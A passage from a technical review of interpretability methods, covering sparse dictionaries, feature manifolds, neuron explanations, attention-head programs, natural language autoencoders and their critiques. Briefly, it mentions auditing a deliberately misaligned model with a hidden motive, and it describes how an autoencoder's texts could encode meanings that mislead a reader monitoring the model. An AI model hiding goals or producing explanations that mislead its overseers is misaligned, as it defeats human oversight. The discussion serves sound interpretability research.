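So far, the candidates for the network's units have all been single directions, but some features seem to need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used SAEs to find features that do not split into independent directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles. Interventions indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for tasks like working out which day comes a certain number of days after another. The small networks that learned modular addition also use circles to compute their answers.

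The weekday circle is now in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits it with sentences that express different degrees of uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". These sentences can help distinguish a real ring from seven separate directions that happen to form one. If the network mixes the directions for Monday and Thursday equally, the result lies near the centre, at 22% of the ring's radius. If it moves along the ring from Monday to Thursday, it stays at the full radius and passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

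There is also evidence for curves in a larger model. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position on a curve, and attention heads twist the curve to estimate how much room is left. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this account with interventions. They also found character sequences that disrupt the model's counting, much as optical illusions disrupt human vision.

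A sparse dictionary breaks such a curve into many features, each active over a limited range of counts. "A curve that represents the number of characters so far" describes the whole curve compactly, but someone reading the features one at a time would see only separate ranges of counts.

A circle shows why training produces these pieces. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points around a circle, which has only two dimensions. The larger SAEs covered it with shorter arcs and had a slightly lower loss. If $n$ directions of length 1 are evenly spaced around the circle and reconstruct every point exactly, the lowest possible average sum of activations is

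$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

This is 1.27 for 4 features, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24, so the sparsity penalty keeps falling as features are added, even though the circle stays the same. The number of features in a dictionary is therefore a poor measure of how many things a network represents.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two good ways to represent a curved object. A small group of features can span the space that contains the object, as two perpendicular directions do for a circle, or many features can each cover one region of the object. They found that real SAEs tend to mix fragments of both, which they call dilution.

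This may also explain some of the disagreement between seeds. Two dictionaries can describe the same curve but divide it at different places, so their features don't match. Comparing whole groups of features might then show more agreement than comparing single features. However, the network's own neurons can also divide the curve into ranges, so the division does not always come from the dictionary. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that seven of eight such character-count features closely followed the activity of a single neuron.

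### What the reconstruction leaves out

Every dictionary also leaves some of the network's activity unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested whether this error consists of rarer features that a larger dictionary would find. It divided the error into a part that can be predicted by a linear function of the original activations and a part that cannot.

When the researchers trained a new SAE on each of the two parts, the one for the nonlinear part had a higher reconstruction error than the other, and its features were less interpretable. The nonlinear part may therefore contain fewer undiscovered features, and enlarging the dictionary might never be enough to describe it well.

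The result does not show whether the nonlinear error affects the network's computation. The error could contain features with no short description, features whose shape a list of directions captures badly, or errors that the SAE itself introduces. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that all the network's features have compact descriptions, because the exceptions could be in the unexplained part.

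### Choosing a dictionary by description length

If larger dictionaries always allow sparser descriptions, sparsity cannot determine the right size. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest total message. Suppose a sender wants to transmit a network's activations to someone who already has the dictionary. For each token, the sender must state which features are active and how strongly. The number of bits is at most about

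$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

where $L_0$ is the number of active features, $B$ is the number of bits for each activation and $D$ is the size of the dictionary. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, needs about 1,405 bits per token if $B=7$. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, although the comparison flatters the SAE because it reproduces only 93% of the variance.

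At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every possible text. Only one feature would be active for each text, which is as sparse as possible, but its index would be very long. For texts of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, the index takes about 1,999 bits, and the total is about 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The ordinary SAE has the shortest message under either figure.

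The dictionary also has to be sent once. The SAE's decoder has about 19 million numbers, each sent with 8 bits. The saving of 3,971 bits per token would offset this after roughly 39,000 tokens, which is very little text for a language model. A dictionary with one feature per data point never offsets its own size, because it grows as fast as the data.

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the idea to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by comparing SAEs with equal reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs had features that looked like whole digits from the training data, while the least sparse had features that looked like small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had intermediate sparsity, and its features looked like pen strokes that could be used in several digits.

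Description length also provides a rule for when to add a separate feature for a combination. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time and independent of each other. Recording the two separately takes 0.938 bits per input on average. Using three features instead, for "only A", "only B" and "both", reduces the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19 but increases the description length to 0.954 bits. If A and B instead occur together 9% of the time, the three-feature version takes only 0.598 bits, so adding the combined feature is worthwhile.

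Choosing the shortest message does not guarantee a unique dictionary, since two different dictionaries could give messages of almost the same length. For the message to help a person, each feature must also be understandable on its own, and Ayonrinde and colleagues add this requirement. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) favour description length over counting active features. But they worry that explanations based on SAEs may be too easy to adjust, because researchers can add features without a clear reason and some features have little effect on what the network does.

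Description length scores a dictionary as a whole. An earlier study of a vision model graded its features one at a time. In 2024, Fel, Béthune and colleagues, in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. They gave each feature $z$ the complexity score

$$K(z,x)=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I\big(f_\ell(x)\to z\big)$$

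where $f_\ell(x)$ is the network's state after layer $\ell$ on image $x$, and $I$ measures how well a linear probe can predict the feature from that state. A feature that a probe can read from the first layers has a low score, and one that appears only at the end has a high score.

Colours, lines and watermarks were among the simplest features, while whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. Complex features appeared later in training and tended to matter less to the network's decisions. This gives some hope that the most important features can be described briefly. But the score measures how much of the network's computation comes before a feature, not how long its description is. A feature computed by repeating one simple step many times can score as complex, yet it could still have a short description.

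### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a practical way to divide up a network's activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Someone who wants to detect citations of court cases needs a feature that responds to them reliably, even if another training run would not have found the same feature.

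This defence is sound for tasks that can be tested directly. A feature is useful if it predicts some behaviour on new text, or if changing it alters the model's answers in the intended way, even when it is a combination or a piece of a curve. The random baselines make such tests more demanding, since a dictionary must outperform a mostly random one before its success is strong evidence about the features it learned.

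The defence is much weaker for claims about what a network lacks. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. Searching one dictionary cannot establish this, because the relevant feature might appear only in a larger dictionary or one trained with another seed, or it might be in the part of the activations that no dictionary has captured.

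## Replacing components with sentences and programs

The most direct test of a description is to remove the component it describes, use the description in its place and measure how well the network still works. For a feature labelled "citations of court cases", a reader given only this label and the text must supply the feature's activation on every token. A language model can act as the reader, so researchers can run this test on thousands of features.

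### Scoring a sentence by simulation

The idea of replacing components with descriptions began as a way to score the descriptions. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, then to simulate each neuron by predicting its activations from the description alone. They scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

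More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. In its summary of the work, which has the same title, OpenAI suggests that some neurons may have no short description and notes that these descriptions cover only when a neuron is active. A neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help to count sentences.

Even the best descriptions did worse on a stricter test. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They took each description to mean that the neuron is active on every phrase that fits it and on no others. On average, 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron, and 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted the description. For example, a neuron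 labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The simulation score misses such errors because it uses only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to 2000. If 1% of passages mention 2001, there is about a 5% chance that any of the five random ones does, so the wrong label will usually get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues instead drew examples from everything the label covers. Half of these would mention 2001, so the error would be obvious.

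They also used interchange interventions to test whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. For the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing the activations of the neurons that carry the year with their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Groups of neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as random groups on most tasks. Groups chosen by comparing activations directly did far better, so relevant neurons existed but the labels did not identify them.

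### A layer run from its labels

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran the full replacement test, using transcoder features instead of neurons. They trained a transcoder on one MLP of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features of which 32 are active on each token:

$$f(x)=W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x+b_1)+W_{\text{skip}}\,x+b_2$$

$W_{\text{skip}}$ is an extra linear path from input to output, which made the transcoder more accurate. Paulo and Belrose replaced $W_1x+b_1$, the part that determines which features are active. For each feature, they gave Llama 3 8B a one-sentence label and a passage, and had it rate how strongly the last token should activate the feature. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by Llama's probabilities, then calibrated the result and kept the 32 largest values. $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ remained tables of numbers, so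 the sentences had to describe only when each feature is active, not what it adds to the network.

The transcoder alone raised Pythia's loss to that of a checkpoint from 25% of the way through training. When every feature's activation was predicted from its label, the loss matched a checkpoint from 10–15% of the way through, about the same as setting the layer's output to zero. A predictor that ignored the labels and predicted that every feature was inactive would have done almost as well. Replacing a random selection of features was worse than deletion. A sparse autoencoder on the same layer's residual stream gave similar results.

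The main problem is false activations. The specificity of a predictor is the share of inactive features that it correctly calls inactive. A specificity of 99% sounds excellent, but on each token it produces

$$0.01\times(32{,}768-32)\approx 327$$

false activations. Even if the predictor also found all 32 active features, 91% of the features it called active would be wrong. The specificity that Paulo and Belrose observed was around 80%, which implies about 6,500 false activations per token. Reducing them to about 33, roughly one for each true activation, would take a specificity of 99.9%.

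This problem doesn't show up in ordinary interpretability scores. Paulo and Belrose ranked labels by testing each one on 100 passages where the feature is active and 100 where it is not. A label with 99% specificity makes about one mistake on the inactive passages and looks nearly perfect. But in ordinary text the average feature is active on only one token in 1,024, so a label that is good enough for recognising a feature can still produce far too many false positives to replace it.

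The calibration step, quantile normalisation, reduces the number of false activations. Llama's raw predictions were much too high, and using them directly made Pythia perform about as badly as a barely trained model. Quantile normalisation ranks Llama's predictions for each feature and replaces each with the value at the same rank among the feature's true activations. If a feature is inactive on 99.9% of tokens, the lowest 99.9% of its predictions become zero.

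This calibration also sets to zero the many correct predictions that Llama did not rank near the top. It requires the true activations, which Paulo and Belrose collected on 10 million tokens, so the calibrated substitute contains information that is not in the sentences.

They could collect predictions for only 10,000 passages, which took about 328 million predictions and included about ten active cases for the average feature. When they instead calibrated to the true activations on the test passages, the rewritten model did better than deletion, and they expect that a larger sample would bring a similar gain. The better result is weak evidence for the labels, because the calibration used information from the original network about the test passages.

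The experiment covers one layer of a small model, with one-sentence labels and a reader that is weak by current standards, so it doesn't show whether longer descriptions would work. Paulo and Belrose suggest writing labels from pairs of very similar features, so that each label has to include what distinguishes its feature from the other.

### Python programs for attention heads

Huang and colleagues had suggested that a programming language might be a better medium than English. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried this on attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer. A head's attention pattern is a table $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ and each row adds up to 1. The head's output for token $i$ is

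$$o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector for token $j$ and the table of weights $W_{OV}$ determines what the head moves from one token to another. The programs replace only $A$. They specify where a head looks, while the original weights still determine what it carries from there.

Hayes and colleagues showed a language model, such as Claude Sonnet 4, examples of an attention head's patterns on simple children's stories. They asked it to write a Python function that takes a sentence and returns the head's attention pattern. They then showed it the function's best and worst results and let it revise the function once. The functions could use standard software for analysing grammar. The library has 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, and cost about $150 to produce.

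The score for a program is the overlap between its pattern $\hat{A}$ and the real one:

$$\text{IoU}(A,\hat{A})=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Suppose a token gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three tokens, and the program gives a weight of 1 to the first and 0 to the others. Adding up the smaller of the two weights for each token gives 0.7, and adding up the larger gives 1.3, so the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. If the real weight on the first token were 0.9, the overlap would be 82%.

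With the best program for each head, the average overlap was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama 1.1B and 79% for Llama 3.2 3B. The paper's appendix has lower figures of 61% for GPT-2 small and 67% for TinyLlama. BERT, an older model whose heads can attend to both earlier and later tokens, had the lowest overlap.

The best program for a head was usually one that the language model had written for a different head. Only six of GPT-2's 144 heads and one of TinyLlama's 704 were best described by their own program. If a head's own program had no advantage over the others written for that model, about one head per model would match its own program by chance. Choosing from the whole library raised the average overlap from 46% to 61% in GPT-2 and from 28% to 67% in TinyLlama.

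Some of this gain comes from having many programs to choose from. But the gain also suggests that the programs capture patterns common to many heads, such as attending mostly to the first token, rather than the particular rule that one head follows. The description is more compact because a few programs can describe many heads, but those programs don't show much about how the heads differ.

Hayes and colleagues then ran the models with programs in place of the real patterns, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. Replacing 25% of heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.15. When they gave each head a program from the wrong category, replacing only 5–10% of heads raised perplexity by more than 1,000%.

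Deletion is a harder baseline to beat than a wrong program, which disrupts the model by moving information from the wrong places. In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing heads with programs gave lower perplexity than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. This is probably because the easiest heads to describe are often attention sinks. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when it has nothing useful to move, and such heads tend to put nearly all their weight on the first token. A one-line program can match this pattern, but deleting the head works about as well.

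The same problem affects the results on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Programs could replace 30–40% of the models' real attention patterns without a significant drop in accuracy. Hayes and colleagues conclude that programs almost completely capture what these heads do. But deleting the same heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half of them were gone in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. The accuracy scores are therefore no evidence that the programs are right for the heads that are easiest to remove. The heads replaced later provide better evidence, because replacing them with programs preserves accuracy better than deleting them.

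A program can also match a head's pattern without following the network's steps, because the program works from the text, sometimes with a grammar parser, while the head works from vectors that earlier layers computed.

### Text trained to carry an activation

In these experiments, a language model wrote the description first and researchers tested it afterwards. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) makes the test part of the training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation vector $h$ into an English text $z$, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. Training reduces the squared distance

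$$\|h-\text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The text describes everything the activation represents at one token and one layer, not a single feature.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. They first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text that produced each activation, and after this stage the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance. Then the verbaliser writes several texts for each activation, and reinforcement learning favours the ones that let the reconstructor get closest to the original activation. This second stage, in which the reconstructor also trains, raises the explained variance to 60–80%.

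This objective doesn't require readable English. In early runs without the first stage, some texts became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The final method therefore also penalises the verbaliser for moving away from its initial style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code, since paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly.

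Editing the NLA's text can change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA's text at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. Adding their difference to the model's own activation made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

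A closer equivalent of the replacement test is to replace the original activation with one reconstructed from the edited text. This did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it did change the rhyme in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. The text evidently contains information the model uses, but it is not always an adequate substitute for the activation.

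NLAs also helped researchers find out why models misbehave. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA's texts repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. In another test, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. With an NLA, it could succeed without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

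But many statements in the texts were false. For example, the text for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentions. The error rate did not fall during training. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about specific details. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to identify which statements were false.

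### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In the headline of its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic promised to turn "Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction cannot support such a claim, because it tests whether a text contains enough information to recover an activation, not whether the text's claims about the activation are true.

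Their example is a text saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second describes what it does. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, the second can be true, false or missing without changing the score. If the second part does affect the reconstruction, training rewards whatever wording moves the vector closer to the original, whether or not that wording is true.

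Šekrst and Geld accept that editing the texts can change the model's behaviour, but they think this shows less than it seems to. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in texts about a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model switched towards odd numbers. This shows that the activation affects the choice, but not whether it is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, because the same edit could work in all three cases. In the deletion experiment, false statements close to the passage's subject mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score measures closeness to the subject and not truth.

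The argument is sound as a point about the training objective, though its clearest examples are idealised and it includes no new experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also presented NLAs as a source of hypotheses and checked their case studies by other methods. Šekrst and Geld respond that such checks are hardest where NLAs would be most useful. For instance, nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. They propose using interventions to test a sample of the claims about what an activation does, reporting those claims separately from the identifying details, and publishing error rates, with stricter requirements when more is at stake.

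Several experiments support the critique. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested a publicly released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B by changing 1,517 specific claims in its texts, one at a time, to false alternatives. The reconstructions were 84% of the way from chance to perfect, but only about 2% of the changes made them detectably worse. The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test has low sensitivity. Paraphrasing a text preserved its score, but masking the content words destroyed the score, so most of the information seems to be in the text's general subject.

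Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four released NLAs. Given only the texts these NLAs produced, a language model could pick the true continuation of a passage out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet the passage contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims in those texts. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate. The figures on claims measure agreement with the passage, so they do not directly show how often claims about the model's internal processing are wrong.

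Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that no reconstruction score can establish what the words mean to a reader. Suppose the verbaliser swapped "rewarded" and "penalised" in every text, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructions would not change, so neither would the score, but anyone who believed the texts would have reward and penalty backwards.

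In Denamganaï's experiments, readers of NLA texts could usually tell which conversation an activation came from, but could barely distinguish a true account of the conversation from close false ones. A language model that read the NLA texts got 12% of the way from its baseline to a perfect ranking on Qwen 2.5 7B and about 25% on Gemma 3 12B, compared with at least 92% when it read the conversations. In another test, a linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but the text contained little of this information.

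Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the critique directly. The closest to a reply is Bazzani and Mossing (2026), *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Mossing also worked on the original method. They built tests with known answers for an NLA on Qwen3 8B. In one test, Qwen had to infer facts about a writer, such as their native language, and was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA texts than when it read the writing itself. The NLA can therefore bring out information that the model has but does not report.

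They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing this throughout training made the texts vague, but doing it for the last 50 steps substantially increased the share of accurate claims. This improves on reconstruction alone, but the reward covers only claims that can be checked against the passage. It does not cover claims about what an activation does, which are the critique's main target.

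Bazzani and Mossing's other results fit the critique better. With longer training, reconstruction improved but scores fell on two tests, one about mathematical reasoning and one about when a book was written. Neither longer training nor a better design improved results on whether a hint had caused an answer. They suggest that the activations may contain little information of this kind. Denamganaï's probe results show that in at least two other models, the activations contained the information but it was missing from the text.

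### How sentences compare with programs

Programs are more precise than sentences. More than 30% of the descriptions that Bills and colleagues generated contain the phrase "related to", which can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" would cover all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. A Python function is unambiguous because it returns a definite number for every pair of tokens. It can still be wrong, but anyone who runs it will find the same errors.

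Whether a sentence or a program is the shorter description depends on whether we count the model or interpreter needed to use it. A ten-word label is much shorter than most functions, but turning the labels into activations took Llama 3 8B, a model 50 times the size of the whole network that contained the layer. A Python function needs only an interpreter and perhaps a grammar parser. The label is short for a person who wants to understand a feature, since that person already knows English, but not as a working part of a network, which would also need the model that interprets it. NLA texts are long even without counting that model. Each can run to about 500 tokens, so describing every activation at one layer for a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens.

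Programs are also easier to test than sentences. Running one on new text takes little compute, and any mismatch is an error in the program. When a sentence leads to a wrong prediction, either the description is bad or the reader has misunderstood it, and it is hard to tell which. With an NLA, even a successful reconstruction is ambiguous, because the reconstructor may rely on a different part of the text than the one that interests a person.

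So far programs have done better than sentences in replacement tests, but the tests involved different components. The programs replaced attention patterns, many of which are simple, and left $W_{OV}$ untouched, while the sentences were used to predict tens of thousands of varied MLP features. Part of the programs' advantage may therefore come from an easier task. To find out how much, researchers would need to describe the same components in both ways and compare each replacement with deleting the component.

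## Testing simplified models with changed inputs and interventions

A simplified model that matches a network on ordinary text may still give different outputs on unfamiliar text, or reach the same outputs by different steps. Researchers test for the first problem by changing the inputs, and for the second by changing values inside the network.

### Brackets in unfamiliar patterns

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave one of the earliest clear demonstrations of the first problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on strings of brackets such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. Each transformer had to predict the type of each closing bracket, which depends on the most recent unmatched opening bracket. After "([]", for instance, the only possible closing bracket is ")", because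 the square brackets already match each other. The tests covered only matching brackets at least 10 positions apart.

The network had two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP. The first layer calculates how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses this depth to find the right opening bracket. To do so, the attention head compares a query vector for the current position with a key vector for each earlier position, and attends most to the best match. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head in three ways:

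- They found the directions in which the keys and queries varied most over 1,000 training strings, and kept only the first few.
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the best match, which is called one-hot attention and requires no data.

A simplified network with only four dimensions made nearly 100% of the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original got almost every bracket right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Simplifying the network by clustering had the same weakness. Someone who tested the simplified version only on familiar patterns might rely on it and wrongly expect the original to fail on new ones.

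This is probably because the directions with the most variation are not always the ones that matter most. The simplified vectors captured coarse properties, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the network needs on harder strings. An eight-dimensional version made many of the same mistakes as the original at shallow depths, attending two levels too high or too low. It also failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

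One-hot attention had the opposite problem. It matched the network closely on familiar and unfamiliar patterns, but it did slightly better than the network on strings nested more deeply than in training, where the network was right about 75% of the time. Suppose the network gives 40% of its attention to the correct bracket, "(", and 30% to each of two "[" brackets. The square brackets get more attention in total, so the network may predict "]". One-hot attention uses only the bracket with the most attention and gives the right answer, so it describes a better algorithm than the one the network runs.

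The problem also appeared in larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for predictions that require exact copying or matching, such as repeating a variable name. For these, reducing one head to 16 dimensions lowered agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which nearby text often determines. Deeper nesting in Java code caused no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the type of bracket.

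Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help. But Friedman and colleagues point out that simplification can remove a feature because it varies too little, even if that feature is important on unfamiliar inputs.

### Features that change when the wording does

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether a text still activates the same dictionary features after small changes in wording. They used SAEs and transcoders for five families of language models and changed each text in three ways. The smallest change replaced one content word with a synonym from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The next replaced every content word before the token under study, and the largest had a language model rephrase the whole sentence.

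The overlap score compares the 20 most active features before and after each change. It is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If 10 of the 20 features remain, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives averages over all layers.

| Model | Dictionary | One synonym | All content words | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
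| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The paper's most extreme figures, a 73% drop for one synonym and a 95% drop for rephrasing, come from the worst layer of one dictionary, the GPT-2 SAE. The averages are less extreme, but rephrasing still left only about 5 to 14 of the top 20 features in place. These tests can find bad cases but cannot rule out worse ones from other rewordings.

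Changed features are a fault in the dictionary only if the network is still doing the same thing as before, and the network's most likely next token changed for 21% of the single-synonym edits. A synonym can also change the meaning, as when "correct" replaces "right" in "turn right", in which case the features should change. The overlap therefore measures the combined sensitivity of the network and the dictionary. A high overlap also doesn't prove that a dictionary is good, since one that always reported the same 20 features would score perfectly.

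### δ-equivalence

For this reason, Ladner and Althoff also measured how closely each dictionary follows its layer. A transcoder TC is δ-equivalent to an MLP if

$$\|\text{MLP}(h)-\text{TC}(h)\|_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every } h \text{ in } \mathcal{H}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of possible inputs to the layer, and the bars with the subscript ∞ mean the largest difference in any single entry. If the MLP's output is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the transcoder's is (1.7, −0.9, 0.6), δ must be at least 0.3. For an SAE, the comparison is between $h$ and its reconstruction.

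The set $\mathcal{H}$ is a continuous region that contains the activations for the reworded texts and everything between them. Testing over a region can reveal errors that don't appear on a single input. For example, the memorising unit in Olah's toy transcoder gave exactly the right output on the input it had memorised, (1, 1, 1, 0, …). If the first entry rises to 1.1, the first three outputs of the original layer become (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder's become (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). Any region containing this changed input therefore requires δ to be at least 0.1.

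Nobody can test every point in a continuous region, so Ladner and Althoff calculated lower and upper limits on the smallest possible δ. They found the lower limit by searching for inputs on which the two outputs differ greatly. They found the upper limit with a verifier, a program that calculates a range guaranteed to contain every difference between the outputs.

For the SAE on layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier proved a δ below 1. This is a weak guarantee, since rewording the text changed the network's own activations by similar amounts. The results were worse in later layers, where the lower limits also rose, so the verifier's conservative estimates can't be the only reason. Transcoders generally had larger gaps than SAEs, as expected, because they must reproduce a computation and not just their input.

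Retraining reduced the error much more than it stabilized the features. Ladner and Althoff retrained an SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 to keep its error small over the whole region. The proven limit on its error fell by about 90%, and the SAE used 81% fewer active features. But for only two or three of the top 20 features could the verifier guarantee a place in the top 20 after rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording. The guarantee covers the worst case, so more features may stay in the top 20 in practice.

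These guarantees cover one layer at a time. Combining them into a guarantee for the whole model would require larger regions, about five times larger for layer 6. Ladner and Althoff describe their method as verifying "mechanism equivalence", but δ-equivalence compares only a layer's outputs. Two layers that compute the same function by different steps are δ-equivalent even with δ = 0, so researchers have to intervene to compare the steps.

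### How Anthropic checked its attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, so what it implies about the original model is only a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues tested these hypotheses in several ways, most simply by comparing outputs. Their full replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about half the prompts. Agreement depends heavily on the prompts used. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on that paper's own prompts.

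The next test compared the influence predicted by the graph with the effect of deleting features in the original model. To calculate influence, Ameisen and colleagues scaled the arrows into each node so that their absolute sizes add up to 1, and collected them in a table $A$. Total influence is then

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $A$ gives the direct influences, $A^2$ those with one step in between, and so on. Suppose one feature supplies 10% of the output's input directly. It also supplies half of the input to a second feature, which supplies 40% of the output's input. The first feature's total influence is $0.1+0.5\times0.4=0.3$.

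In one test, researchers deleted every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. The Spearman correlation between influence in the graphs and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features identically. The graphs were fairly good at predicting which effects would be large, but the test did not distinguish positive effects from negative ones.

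Some of this agreement was built into the test, because Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed. With those fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another follows almost automatically from the weights. Indirect effects are more informative. If feature A excites B in the graph, and B excites C, then suppressing A will almost certainly reduce B, but it may not reduce C.

The predictions held only partly in an addition problem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the others mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for the 9 should likewise give 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that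 the paths are separate, but it doesn't establish exactly what each one computes.
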